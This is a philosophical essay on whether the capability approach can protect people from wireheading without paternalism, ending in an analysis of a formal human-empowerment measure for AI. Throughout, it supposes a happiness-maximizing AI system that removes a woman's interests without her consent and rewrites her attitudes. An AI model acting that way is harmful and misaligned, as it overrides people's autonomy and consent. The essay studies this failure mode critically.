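# Capabilities or achieved functionings: protecting people from wireheading without paternalism

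## What capabilities, functionings, paternalism and wireheading are

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going and what a society owes them. It focuses on what people are able to do and be, while rival frameworks focus on their happiness or income. The Indian economist Amartya Sen introduced it in lectures in 1979, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it, with a list of central capabilities for states to guarantee. Many capability theorists hold that a just policy secures these abilities and lets each person decide whether and how to use them. For example, someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, and someone with the right to vote may choose not to.

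That rule assumes that people with options have some motive to use them, and they usually do. But a person could keep every option and lose all interest in using any of them, and an AI system built to maximize human happiness might cause this. If so, perhaps policy should aim at something other than capabilities, such as what people actually achieve or how far their lives result from their own aims and decisions (exercised agency). Or it could treat the power to form aims and care about them as a capability that needs its own protection.

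### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished, being healthy or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) separates the two by asking what people can do and be (their capabilities) and what they are actually achieving (their functionings).

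A capability is a real freedom, which a legal right alone may not provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way of getting there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. A woman who could easily vote but chooses not to has the capability without the functioning. Possessions are also a poor guide to capabilities. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who has learned to ride, in a place with decent roads and no custom against women cycling, but little or none to someone without those advantages. Capability theorists call such circumstances conversion factors, because they affect how well a person can convert a resource into a functioning.

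It also matters which options a person can combine. The same encyclopedia article gives the example of a poor single parent who could either take a job with long hours or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both. Listing her opportunities separately would make her situation look better than it is. A person's capability set therefore consists of all the combinations of functionings open to her, from which she realizes one.

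Sen put this into symbols in 1985, and Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, explains the notation. Begin with *x*, the bundle of commodities a person has. A function *c* turns commodities into their useful characteristics (bread into nutrients, say), and it is the same for everyone. A second function, *f*, describes how this particular person uses those characteristics, given her body, skills and circumstances. The result is

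*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

where *b* is a vector, a list with one entry for each thing she is or does. She might have used her goods differently, or obtained different ones. Let *F* stand for all the ways of using goods that are available to her and *X* for all the bundles she can get hold of. Her capability set is then

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }

*Q* is the set of lives a person could lead, and *b* is the life she does lead. For Sen, her well-being depends on *b*, and what he calls her advantage depends on *Q*.

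The definition of a capability doesn't include what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines real freedom as having the means to achieve something "if one wishes to", whether or not one does. Wants are left out for a good reason. A man with no interest in voting still has the right to vote, and a measure that counted him as lacking it would treat his tastes as a deprivation.

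Why keep *Q* at all, if *b* already describes the life a person leads? Sen's best-known answer concerns two people who are both starving. One is very poor and has no alternative. The other goes without food for religious reasons. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, assumes that they are undernourished to exactly the same extent, so their vectors have the same entry for nourishment. But the faster's *Q* contains a well-fed life and the poor woman's does not. A government that looked only at *b* would treat the two alike. (Sen also allows the difference to go into the description of the functioning itself, so that fasting becomes a different "refined" functioning from starving.)

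In Sen's second case, a person can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable. Her life goes on as before, but Sen thinks it reasonable to say that she has lost something. In standard consumer theory she has lost nothing, just as a shopper is exactly as well off when her budget shrinks to the one basket she would have bought anyway. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, calls it a non sequitur to conclude from an unchanged choice that freedom is unchanged. He also separates the amount of freedom a person has from the importance of that freedom to her well-being. In this case *Q* shrinks while *b* stays the same. Although Sen's example does not explore it, *b* can also dwindle while *Q* stays the same.

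### Paternalism and perfectionism

Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities to functionings chiefly because they do not want the state to choose how people live. Claassen (2014) argues in *Capability Paternalism* that a capability theory calls for paternalist government action to the extent that it requires government to promote specific functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities.

Claassen defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty to prevent harm to that person. An offer she can refuse is not paternalist, because it doesn't interfere with her liberty. A ban on drunk driving does interfere with drivers' liberty, but mostly to protect other people on the road, so it is mostly not paternalist either. Paternalism is soft when the person's choice is not voluntary and hard when it is. Suppose a woman is about to drink from a glass of solvent. Grabbing her arm is soft paternalism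 if she thinks the glass holds water, since she has not chosen to drink solvent, and hard paternalism if she knows what is in it and wants to drink it.

Many liberals accept soft paternalism but reject hard paternalism. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg did so on grounds of personal sovereignty. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that preventing self-harm is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the harmful conduct is less than substantially voluntary. This view is fairly easy to apply to the glass of solvent, but much harder to apply to a person whose wants someone else has altered, because she may know all the facts and feel no reluctance.

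*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly than Claassen does. Its definition covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty, provided that it is for her own good and goes against her will, lacks her consent or disregards her values. A machine that rewired a woman's wants for her benefit would be paternalistic by this definition even if it didn't restrict her liberty. Under Claassen's narrower definition the case is doubtful, because she loses no options and the machine adds pleasure rather than averting harm. The narrower definition suits the assessment of government remedies because it focuses on who is stopped from doing what, but it doesn't follow that a machine which isn't paternalistic by that definition has respected her.

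Perfectionism is a different charge from paternalism. A policy is perfectionist if it rests on a particular view of the good life, whether or not it makes anyone live that way. A state that subsidizes opera because opera improves people is perfectionist, even if nobody has to attend. A seat-belt law is paternalist, but it rests only on the view that people are better off uninjured. Capability theorists sometimes conflate the two charges. When they say that aiming at capabilities avoids favouring one account of a good life, they are answering the charge of perfectionism at least as much as the charge of paternalism.

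Utilitarians ask what right anyone has to reject a person's own utility. Sen replies that being happy is not an act of valuing, since someone may still value a thing she has learned to be happy without. On his account, the question of paternalism arises when others reject a person's own evaluation of her life, not when they decline to take her happiness as proof that she is doing well.

### Wireheading a person

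Wireheading literally means direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. AI researchers also use the word for a machine tampering with its own reward signal, which is a different problem. Applied to people, it can cover any method of producing pleasure or contentment directly, by electrode, drug or subtler means, so that the feeling no longer depends on how the person's life goes. A wireheaded person would feel the same whether a friend visited or a job fell through.

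The concern about AI is that a simple objective can leave out things people value. Suppose designers instruct a powerful system to make people as happy as possible. The system could improve their health, work and friendships, but this is slow, works better for some people than for others and tends to wear off as they get used to it. It could instead produce the feeling of happiness directly, which may be quicker and more dependable. An objective that counts only happiness gives the system no reason to choose the slower way. Most people would count autonomy as part of a good life, but this objective omits it. The system could therefore disregard autonomy without any malfunction or ill will.

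Capability theorists reject that objective. They count happiness as one functioning among others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains. Sen gives the example of a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied with his lot. Sen asks whether anyone can believe that the man is doing well just because he feels satisfied. The man has an adaptive preference, which is a preference that deprivation or a lack of options has shaped in a way that casts doubt on its authority. An observer can tell that he is badly off without looking into his mind, because he is ill and poor and his *Q* is small, whereas wireheading could leave a person's *Q* intact.

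It could happen in more than one way. An AI system might add a pleasure so strong that it crowds out a person's other motives. Her love of the piano would remain but be too weak to compete, and she might well go back to playing if the stimulation stopped. Or the system might remove the motives themselves. She would then be content without any great pleasure, because she would want nothing she lacked, and she would have no old interest to return to when the procedure ended.

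A person might also ask for either of these, knowing what it involves. Her state afterwards could be the same as if it had been done without asking her, but the question of paternalism changes. Anyone who stops her beforehand interferes with a voluntary choice about her own life, which is hard paternalism. It is less clear whether reversing the change later is also hard paternalism, because the wishes that led to her request may be gone by then.

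### The eight-option example

A simplified case shows which part of this troubles capability theory. A woman has eight pursuits open to her. She can teach, sing in a choir, garden, sit on the town council, play chess, learn Portuguese, run, and help to bring up her grandchildren. She has time for at most three, and currently teaches and sings. Then an AI system that maximizes happiness removes her interest in all eight without asking her. She is healthy and content, and if a friend suggests singing again, she says she would rather not. Yet the school would take her back tomorrow, the choir has kept her place, and she still has her money, her voice and the use of her legs.

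We can write *b* as a row of eight entries, with 1 for each pursuit she follows and 0 for each one she doesn't. Before the change it is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and afterwards it is all zeros. *Q* contains every row with at most three 1s. One row has no 1s, 8 have one, 28 have two and 56 have three, so *Q* contains 93 possible lives. The same 93 are open to her after the change. They always included the row of zeros, since she was always free to do none of these things. She has moved from one member of *Q* to another, and the approach leaves such moves to the person.

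Valuing the set as a whole, instead of listing its members, does not obviously help. One rule gives a set the value of its best member, and the best of the 93 lives is still there. Another rule counts members, and she has 93 both before and after. Schokkaert reports a proof by the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) that counting is the only rule compatible with three seemingly innocuous conditions: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, a pair of options offers more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets never changes their order. Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are, and Schokkaert concludes that preferences have to come in somehow. It is then unclear which preferences to use, because the set is worth as much as ever by the woman's old preferences, while by her present ones none of its options is worth pursuing.

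We could add contentment to the vector as a ninth entry, since happiness is also a functioning. That might even make her situation look better, because a life both idle and contented may not have been open to her before. A theorist could reply that the ability to take an interest in things is a personal conversion factor, like health and reading skills, so *F* has shrunk and *Q* has shrunk with it. The formula is compatible with that reading, although the usual definition, which includes the phrase "if one wishes to", does not suggest it.

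She might have a neighbour who had the same eight pursuits open to her but, after thinking it over at sixty-five, gave them all up for a quiet life. Unlike the faster and the starving woman, who had the same achievement but different sets, these two women have the same achievement and the same set, so neither *b* nor *Q* shows what went wrong for one of them.

Every proposed policy target therefore faces two tests. The first is whether an official who tracked only that target would notice the change in the first woman. The second is whose choices a government would override by pursuing it. A target that picks out the first woman may also pick out her neighbour, the religious faster and anyone else who has turned down a good option for their own reasons. A government that acted on it would be pressing all of them to take up lives they had freely declined.

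## The case for securing capabilities and leaving their use to the person

Nussbaum answers this worry by arguing that governments should secure the options and leave their use to the person. In 1992 she wrote that laws and public planning should aim at people's capability to function, not at their actual functioning. A government that followed her would make sure the woman in the example could sing, teach or sit on the council, and would take no view on whether she did. It would leave her retired neighbour alone for the same reason.

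*Capabilities for All?* (Begon, 2017) describes how Nussbaum arrived at this position. She started from Aristotle and asked which things are so important that we would not call a life human without them. Some critics complained that she was imposing her own idea of flourishing on everyone else. Others said that if she knew what flourishing was, she ought to care whether people flourished and not merely whether they could. Nussbaum moved towards the first group, and now asks citizens to accept her list of capabilities for political purposes only, as an overlapping consensus, which is an agreement that people with different religions and philosophies can each accept for their own reasons.

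Nussbaum's list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachments; practical reason; affiliation with other people; contact with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum (2014) treats them as entitlements that every citizen can claim as a matter of justice, up to a specified threshold. She offers the list as a blueprint that nations can adapt when working out their own constitutional rights. Begon finds two thresholds in Nussbaum's writings, a lower one for what any human being can claim and a higher one for what citizens can claim from their government. Nussbaum gives practical reason a special place on the list, and for some goods, such as health, she would let a government promote the functioning itself. Otherwise the government's job is done once people have the capability.

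Sen also puts freedom first. His examples of the person who fasts and the woman who loses three styles of life she would not have chosen both show that a record of achievements misses the options people had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes up Marx's concern that individuals should come to dominate chance and circumstance rather than be dominated by them. The opportunities that matter are for lives people "have reason to value", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words. In Robeyns's example, everyone should have the opportunity to belong to a community and practise a religion, and anyone who would prefer to be a hermit or an atheist should have that option too.

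### Respect for people as choosers

Much of the case rests on respect for people's freedom to set their own ends. A government that steers them into a way of life puts its judgement above theirs on a matter that is theirs to settle. Nussbaum says she wants to avoid "being dictatorial about the good", and her theory allows a celibate monk to give up sexual satisfaction for a spiritual life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described someone who would rather have help building a temple than have a decent diet. Begon suggests that Nussbaum could accept this sacrifice but would insist that a just society enable the person to have both.

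On this view, people are entitled to other capabilities whether or not they want to use them, just as they are entitled to the vote. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that if what ultimately matters is the quality of people's lives, it is pointless to provide a capability that improves nobody's life. He also argues that the approach obliges society to "help" people in ways that do them no good by their own standards. Begon replies that a capability theory of justice does not straightforwardly aim at the quality of individual lives. Under such a theory, a government owes people the opportunity. If the theory's success were measured by how well people's lives went, it would be a form of welfarism, which judges policies by people's wellbeing.

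That reply fully protects the neighbour. It is less satisfying for the woman whose interests the AI system removed, because a theory that isn't judged by how lives go gives us no reason to look again when a life goes wrong with its opportunities intact. Nussbaum is less strict, and has written that we could hardly applaud a life with no functioning of any kind, whatever opportunities it contained. But being unable to applaud a life doesn't give us grounds to interfere in it, and neither does respect for people as choosers.

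### Endorsement and force

Another argument starts from wellbeing, as Arneson's does. Olsaretti (2005), in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, holds that a valuable functioning makes a person's life better only if she endorses it, meaning that she has a positive attitude towards it in her own life. Philosophers call this a hybrid account of wellbeing, because it has an objective part and a subjective part. The objective part covers people who want worthless things. If a man wants to spend the day staring at the ceiling and does so, it is hard to see what good it does him. The subjective part covers people who are alienated from worthwhile things, such as an artist who creates a masterpiece and then disowns it.

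Olsaretti then links endorsement to freedom. On her account, a person is forced to do something when she does it because every alternative is unacceptable, for instance because someone would punish her severely. A woman who takes part in community life only to escape punishment is unlikely to value it in the way that would make it good for her. People are more likely to endorse what they do when they have chosen it freely, and they are better placed to choose freely when they can decline. The freedom to decline therefore serves wellbeing, even among people who never use it. Olsaretti uses this argument to defend Sen against G. A. Cohen, who charged the capability approach with an implausibly "athletic" view of wellbeing.

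Forcing people to do something can weaken their endorsement of it without changing their behavior much. A flight attendant might exercise three times a week because her airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule, she would still exercise, perhaps twice a week, and entirely for her own sake. The rule gets her to exercise a little more, but if fear of losing her job has displaced her own reasons, then on the hybrid account the exercise does her less good.

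Later work on the hybrid account extends the argument from force to the removal of options. The flight attendant could stop exercising if she accepted the consequences, but nobody can smoke if the state has made cigarettes impossible to obtain. Removing an option can also undermine endorsement. A ban may make smoking more attractive to some people, and a man whose relatives lock him in with them every Christmas may come to despise gatherings he would otherwise have enjoyed. Wellbeing therefore gives us a reason to protect people's freedom to do things that damage their own wellbeing. The same reason applies to goods that a person can receive without doing anything. A hospital can nourish a patient through a feeding tube, and in that case he needs the freedom to refuse it.

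Olsaretti presents the link between force and lost endorsement as empirical, so how far this argument reaches depends on psychology. She accepts that the link has exceptions. Most people who are forced to eat properly will still endorse being well nourished, and most people would still be glad to be alive if they had no means of killing themselves. For basic biological functionings like these, endorsement gives little reason to protect the freedom to go without. Critics can also object that endorsement depends on what people believe about their freedom. If the man at the Christmas gathering never tries the door, the lock doesn't spoil his evening. The reply is that people mostly know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state may not deceive them about the rest. This is reasonable, but the claim about deception relies on a principle against manipulation that the hybrid account doesn't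 contain.

Olsaretti also argues that an official who sees only that a woman exercises cannot tell whether she values it or has no acceptable alternative. If he also knows that she could have spent the day in bed watching television, he has better grounds for thinking that she endorses the exercise. He could ask her, but liberals tend to dislike a state that questions citizens about their attitudes, and securing the alternatives makes such questions unnecessary. In the eight-option example, this reasoning misleads the official. The woman could sing but doesn't, so he correctly concludes that she would rather not, and has no reason to look further.

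### Valuing freedom as such

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at Pavia, thinks that paternalism returns when someone has to decide which capabilities a government should secure. His *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014) examines three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, each with different implications for paternalism, and finds that capability theorists move between them. He traces this to two worries. Theorists who want to avoid paternalism have reason to emphasise capabilities, because doing so leaves people to choose. But they also want to avoid fetishism, the mistake of valuing a means as though it were the end, and a capability that nobody ever uses can look like a means to nothing. That worry favours emphasising functionings. Nussbaum seems to have both worries when she writes that freedom has intrinsic value and also that capabilities would be "pointless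 and idle" if people never used them.

A theorist who worries mainly about fetishism will say that a capability gets its value from the functioning it leads to. This makes it hard to explain why a government shouldn't promote the functioning directly when people leave the capability unused. In the least paternalist of Carter's three accounts, the government secures certain specific capabilities and leaves their use to the person. Carter still finds this slightly paternalist, because the government must consult a list of functionings that somebody has already judged valuable to know which capabilities to secure. For example, it might pay for an operation that enables a man to walk. Carter would, as far as possible, give him the cash instead, which he could spend on the operation or on something he would rather be able to do.

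Carter's fourth account adds a concern with what he calls the non-specific value of freedom, which he explains in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). The freedom to swim has value because of the good that swimming does. If freedom is also valuable as such, the freedom to swim has further value simply as a freedom, whatever swimming is worth. How much of this further value a person enjoys depends on her overall freedom, aggregated across all the specific things she is free to do. Carter insists that the aggregation must ignore how good the options are. He argues that a measure that gave more weight to better options would measure the other goods that freedom serves and hide the extent of freedom itself.

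Carter thinks only the fourth account removes every trace of paternalism. A government that values freedom as such has a reason to give people options without first deciding that the options are good for them. He adds that any reasons capability theorists have for rejecting this account must come from outside the capability approach. He has also argued that people need freedom as such because they cannot foresee what they will want. Someone who cares only about running when she is thirty may want to learn Portuguese at seventy, and she will then be glad that nobody limited her options to the ones she used to prefer.

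The hybrid account comes close to Carter's conclusion by a different route. The freedom to decline a good does not always help people endorse it. There are biological exceptions, such as the freedom to end one's life, which does little to help most people endorse living. So this benefit cannot give every freedom value. But the argument about the official still applies to every freedom, because any alternative a person could have taken, good or bad, gives an outsider somewhat more reason to believe that she endorses what she does. This gives a state a reason to value freedom in general, though it makes freedom valuable as evidence, which is considerably weaker than what Carter claims.

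Begon argues that justice entitles people to particular capabilities, not to general-purpose freedom. Someone entitled to a range of health care, for example, is not entitled to the equivalent sum to spend on a Stradivarius. But she agrees with Carter that Nussbaum's list depends too heavily on a view of which functionings are good.

### Capabilities as control

Begon discusses people who cannot perform a functioning on Nussbaum's list and don't think their lives are worse for it. The list's entry on bodily integrity includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. Asexual people feel no sexual desire, and although most of them are physically able to have sex, Begon argues that they cannot achieve sexual satisfaction, because satisfaction requires desire. They therefore lack the capability, unlike the celibate monk, who has it and declines to use it. Some autistic people have difficulty imagining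 another person's situation in the way that the entry on affiliation describes. Many asexual and autistic people regard their lives as fully flourishing, so they could never join a consensus that these functionings are essential to human dignity.

Nussbaum could reply that society should offer treatment and let people refuse it. Begon objects only to the justification for the offer, which is that a life without the functioning lacks something good and important. Nussbaum herself calls publicly ranking some citizens beneath others in this way expressive subordination. Begon compares two explanations that a state might give an atheist for protecting religious expression. The atheist has grounds to resent being told that the opportunity for religious expression is essential to any dignified human life, but not to resent being told that religion is part of some reasonable people's idea of a good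 life.

She therefore redefines capabilities as opportunities to control central domains of life. Citizens would ask which parts of life people must control to live with dignity, without having to agree on how best to use that control. Opportunities for sexual satisfaction are replaced by control over sexual expression, which a religious conservative, a celibate person and an asexual person can all want. The capability for bodily health becomes the power to decide on and achieve the bodily condition one prefers, even if most people would call it unhealthy. If deaf people are entitled to the functioning of hearing, a government might offer only cochlear implants, whereas an entitlement to control over their sensory lives lets them also claim schooling in a suitable medium, translators and visible traffic signals.

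Begon concedes that picking out the important domains requires some idea of the valuable functionings within them. She answers that each domain contains many functionings, none of which has to be necessary to a good life. She also concedes that the proposal, like most liberal theories, assumes the value of autonomy, but people may use their control to choose a way of life that makes little active use of it. The neighbour did this when she retired, and on Begon's account nobody should think less of her life for it.

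Begon's discussion of asexuality implies, surprisingly, that the AI system did take capabilities from the other woman. If a functioning can include doing a thing because one wants to, then a person who is unable to want it lacks the capability, even with nothing in her way. The woman could still go to the choir and sing the notes, but she could not sing for the love of it. Yet Begon does not treat a missing desire as a deprivation, and she is right not to, since asexual people have good reason to resent the suggestion that they need repair. So the absence of desire cannot by itself be what is wrong in the woman's case. It also matters that she had the desires and that something else removed them, and defining capabilities as control over domains of life leaves out that history.

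### What the arguments assume about the chooser

Respecting people's ends assumes that they have ends and that those ends are their own. Capability theorists partly acknowledge this when they treat small children differently. Robeyns notes that we will often need to look directly at functionings for children and others who cannot make well-considered choices. The woman does not obviously belong in that group, since she knows her options and gives a clear answer when her friend suggests singing.

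A government might find out more by examining her motives, but Carter gives a reason for it not to. He holds that people count as equals so long as their capacities as agents exceed a certain minimum, even though those capacities differ. Above the minimum, the state owes them what he calls opacity respect. It should take their capacities as given and not assess them, because there is something disrespectful in assessing the capacities that make someone a moral person. He allows that this attitude may not suit every context, but thinks it suits relations between a state and its citizens. It is attractive in the neighbour's case, since she should not have to convince an examiner that she really wants a quiet life. But what happened to the other woman happened entirely inside her, so an official who practised opacity respect would miss it unless it had pushed her below the minimum, and he would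 need some reason to suspect that before he could check.

Carter's measure of freedom assumes less about the chooser than respect does, so it helps even less here. Nobody prevents the woman from doing anything she could do before, so by this measure she is as free as she was. The argument from unforeseen wants does assume that she will have wants in the future. She therefore has good reason to keep her 93 possible lives open if the system removed her eight interests but left her able to form new ones, but she loses that reason if it also removed this ability.

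Endorsement depends on the will in a different way. The hybrid account at least explains what the woman has lost, because she neither achieves nor endorses any of the eight goods. But the policy Olsaretti derives from it is to secure the options, and the woman has them. The derivation also assumes that people usually respond to force with reluctance or resentment, which a sufficiently capable system could change. Suppose it made her teach five days a week and adjusted her attitudes so that she did it wholeheartedly. Teaching is a valuable functioning and she would endorse it, so on the hybrid account as it stands she would be doing well, and her wellbeing would no longer be a reason to leave her free to refuse. A defender would presumably say that endorsement produced this way does not count, just as a liberal state may not trick people into believing they are free. That seems right, but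 the account would then need some test of which endorsements count other than the presence of a positive attitude.

Nussbaum may be better able than the others to argue that the woman has lost a capability, because she takes a capability to include a developed psychological capacity as well as favourable circumstances. The woman's circumstances are as favourable as ever. Whether she still has the psychological capacity to sing depends on whether caring about singing is part of that capacity or only part of deciding to use it.

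## Why open options do not show that a person can still choose

Philosophers of action have long asked what makes a person able to do something she isn't doing. Whether caring about singing is part of being able to sing is one case of this problem. Many philosophers have answered that a person is able to do something provided that she would do it if she chose to. The woman in the eight-option example passes this test for all eight pursuits, and she would still pass it no matter how little interest in them the AI system had left her with.

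### The conditional analysis of ability

According to the conditional analysis, a person is able to do A if and only if she would do A if she chose to. Other versions replace choosing with wanting, intending or trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses trying, and adds that the same points apply to the other versions. In 1748, David Hume similarly defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines. He thought that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this liberty.

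The analysis gets most ordinary cases right. A woman sitting in an armchair can walk, because she would walk if she tried, whereas a woman tied to the chair would fail if she tried. The analysis also defines ability without using the idea of ability, as a good definition should.

The usual definition of a capability has much the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes capabilities as what people can achieve "if they so choose". Read as a conditional, this means that the woman's capabilities include every pursuit she would succeed in if she chose it. If she chose to sing on Thursday, for example, she would walk to the rehearsal and sing. All eight conditionals were true before the AI system changed her and remain true afterwards, because a conditional can be true even if its "if" clause never comes true.

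The distinction philosophers draw between general and specific abilities doesn't help here. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve. A player at the service line with a ball and racquet also has the specific ability, since every prerequisite for serving is in place. Like the player at the line, the woman has both kinds of ability, since nothing keeps her from singing except that she doesn't want to.

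The philosopher Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy containing small round red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since the bowl is within reach and his arm works. But he can't choose to, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example shows that psychological shortcomings can undermine an ability just as external impediments can.

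Several philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Donald Davidson replaced the choice with desires and beliefs, so that a person can do a thing intentionally if she does it whenever her desires and beliefs give her reason to. Lehrer's man would take a red candy if he wanted one, but his aversion prevents him from wanting one, so the problem remains. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes that a person can do A only if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tries to do it, she does A. This gives the right answer about Lehrer's man if no such action is available to him. But the obvious way to explain why an action is practically available to one person and not to another is to say that only the first is able to choose it, which uses the notion of ability that the analysis was supposed to explain.

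An official can accept a circular definition, but in practice he needs to know whether a person could have chosen something when he sees only that she didn't.

He might avoid the difficulty by dividing abilities into psychological and non-psychological ones and making the government responsible only for the second kind. The conditional analysis would then be adequate, and he would never have to examine anyone's motives, which Carter would welcome. But this division leaves a great deal outside the government's responsibility. Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia lives on a street that is always open to him, and he would reach the corner shop if he set out. A health service that treats him restores the man's ability to go out, and it would be especially odd for a capability theorist to deny that he had lost it.

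### Requiring that the person can choose

The natural reply is that a real opportunity to sing includes being able to choose to sing. Nussbaum wrote in 2011, in a passage Brune quotes, that capability means "opportunity to select" and so already includes the freedom to choose. If a phobia or an aversion can take away that freedom, Lehrer's man lacks the capability to eat the red candy, and the woman may lack all eight of her capabilities.

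Austin (2017), in *Turning Capabilities into Functionings*, develops a version of this reply using two school leavers with equally good exam results. Deborah's parents went to university and have always expected her to go, and she does. Nobody close to Christine has been to university. Her family and friends would say that the debt isn't worth it, or that university is not for people like them, and she takes a job in a call centre. No one prevented her from applying. On Austin's account, the two have the same objective capabilities, which depend on their resources and conversion factors, but different effective capabilities, which are the opportunities that remain after a person's practical reasoning (working out what sort of life is good and planning for it) has filtered them. Austin calls practical reason an activation factor, because an option stays dormant until an act of choice activates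 it.

The woman's objective set, *Q*, still has 93 members. Her effective set used to contain many of those lives, but now it may contain only the row of zeros. An official who tracked effective capabilities would notice this change. He would presumably also notice the neighbour, who has ruled out everything except a quiet life.

Austin discusses a broader form of this worry, which Tania Burchardt reported in 2009. Once a theory counts mental states among the things that limit a person's options, it is hard to justify counting some and not others. If all of them count, the only option anyone could have chosen, given everything acting on her, is the one she did choose. Every capability set then shrinks to a single member, and *Q* adds no information to *b*. Austin wants to expose gaps between freedom in principle and real freedom, and Christine's case is a good example of one. Austin can do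 this without counting every mental state, but must distinguish not choosing from being unable to choose.

Being unable to choose something is not always a loss. A lifelong vegetarian may be unable to bring herself to order steak, but she would be puzzled to hear that she lacked an opportunity and alarmed if an official offered to restore it. She has the same sort of inability as Lehrer's man, but hers follows from her values, whereas he might well be glad to be rid of his.

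One plausible test of whether a person can still choose is whether her choices would respond to reasons. Suppose that an old friend of both women dies, and the choir cannot sing at the funeral unless one of them takes a part. The neighbour might well agree, although she would rather stay at home. If the woman whose interests the AI system removed would also agree, then she can still choose to sing, though she has lost the pleasure of it and her everyday reason for going. If nothing anyone could say would move her, she can no more choose to sing than Lehrer's man can choose the red candy. This test concerns what would lead her to choose to sing, whereas the conditional in the analysis of ability concerns what would follow if she did.

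The example fits either answer, because a person who has lost interest in eight pursuits may or may not still be able to take one up for somebody else's sake. An official would also struggle to find out, since he can't arrange a funeral to test whether she would come. Still, the proposal leaves the neighbour's options intact, and it partly explains what it means to say that a capability includes being able to choose.

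### A formal measure with the same gap

Some AI researchers have run into this problem while looking for an objective for AI systems that doesn't depend on guessing what people want. One candidate is people's power to attain whatever they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a measure of that power and name Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. The AI system in their model forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals because, they argue, human goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them. This should appeal to capability theorists who decline to prescribe how people use their options.

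A goal in this model is a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. The robot also has a model of how a person would behave if she had any given goal. From these it calculates *C*, her capability to attain the goal. *C* is 1 if she has already attained it and 0 if time has run out without her doing so. Otherwise

*C*(now) = γ × the expected value of *C*(next step)

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that a goal attained later counts for a little less. If we ignore this discounting, *C* is the probability that she attains the goal if she pursues it.

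*C* is therefore close to a conditional analysis of ability, with a probability in place of "would". The probability is an improvement, because the original analysis implies that a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses wasn't able to hole it, which seems wrong. It is more natural to ask how often she succeeds at putts like that one.

A person's individual power combines her *C* for every goal she might have:

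*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

Here Σ is the sum over all possible goals. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so a person who can bring about any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, and each doubling of her options adds one bit. Because of the logarithm, her power over two unrelated parts of her life is also the sum of her power over each.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham (2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses. The tosses have four possible outcomes in total, each with a probability of one half if its toss is chosen. If ζ were 1, the sum would be 2 for both people. With ζ = 2, the probabilities are squared, so the sum is still 2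 for the certain outcomes but 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the coin tosses. Taking base-2 logarithms gives 1 bit for the certain outcomes and 0 bits for the coin tosses.

They prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who decides which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance picks the outcome whatever she does, with probability 1/*k* for each, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. These two values are equal in size and opposite in sign only when ζ = 2.

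We can now measure the woman's power by treating each of her eight pursuits as a possible goal. Before the AI system changes her, she would succeed at any of them, so *C* is 1 for all eight:

log₂(8 × 1²) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

The system then removes her interest in all eight. The robot still calculates *C* by supposing that she has the goal, so the calculation assumes the interest that the system removed. She would succeed if she pursued any of the eight, so she still has 3 bits.

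Suppose the change also makes her listless, so that she would give up half the time on anything she began. *C* falls to 0.5 for every goal:

log₂(8 × 0.5²) = log₂(8 × 0.25) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

By this measure, she has lost as much as if someone had closed six of the eight pursuits and left her two that she could carry out with certainty. The measure therefore captures a reduced ability to carry out pursuits, but not a lack of aims.

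(The calculation simplifies the model in one respect. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to fall under some possible goal, and a life with none of the eight pursuits falls under none of these. They set the requirement aside themselves when they compare their measure with an older one. Using all 93 lives as the goals instead gives about 6.5 bits, again both before and after the change.)

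The older measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that result from them, meaning the largest amount of information that her actions could carry about what happens next:

*E* = max *I*(*a*; *s*′)

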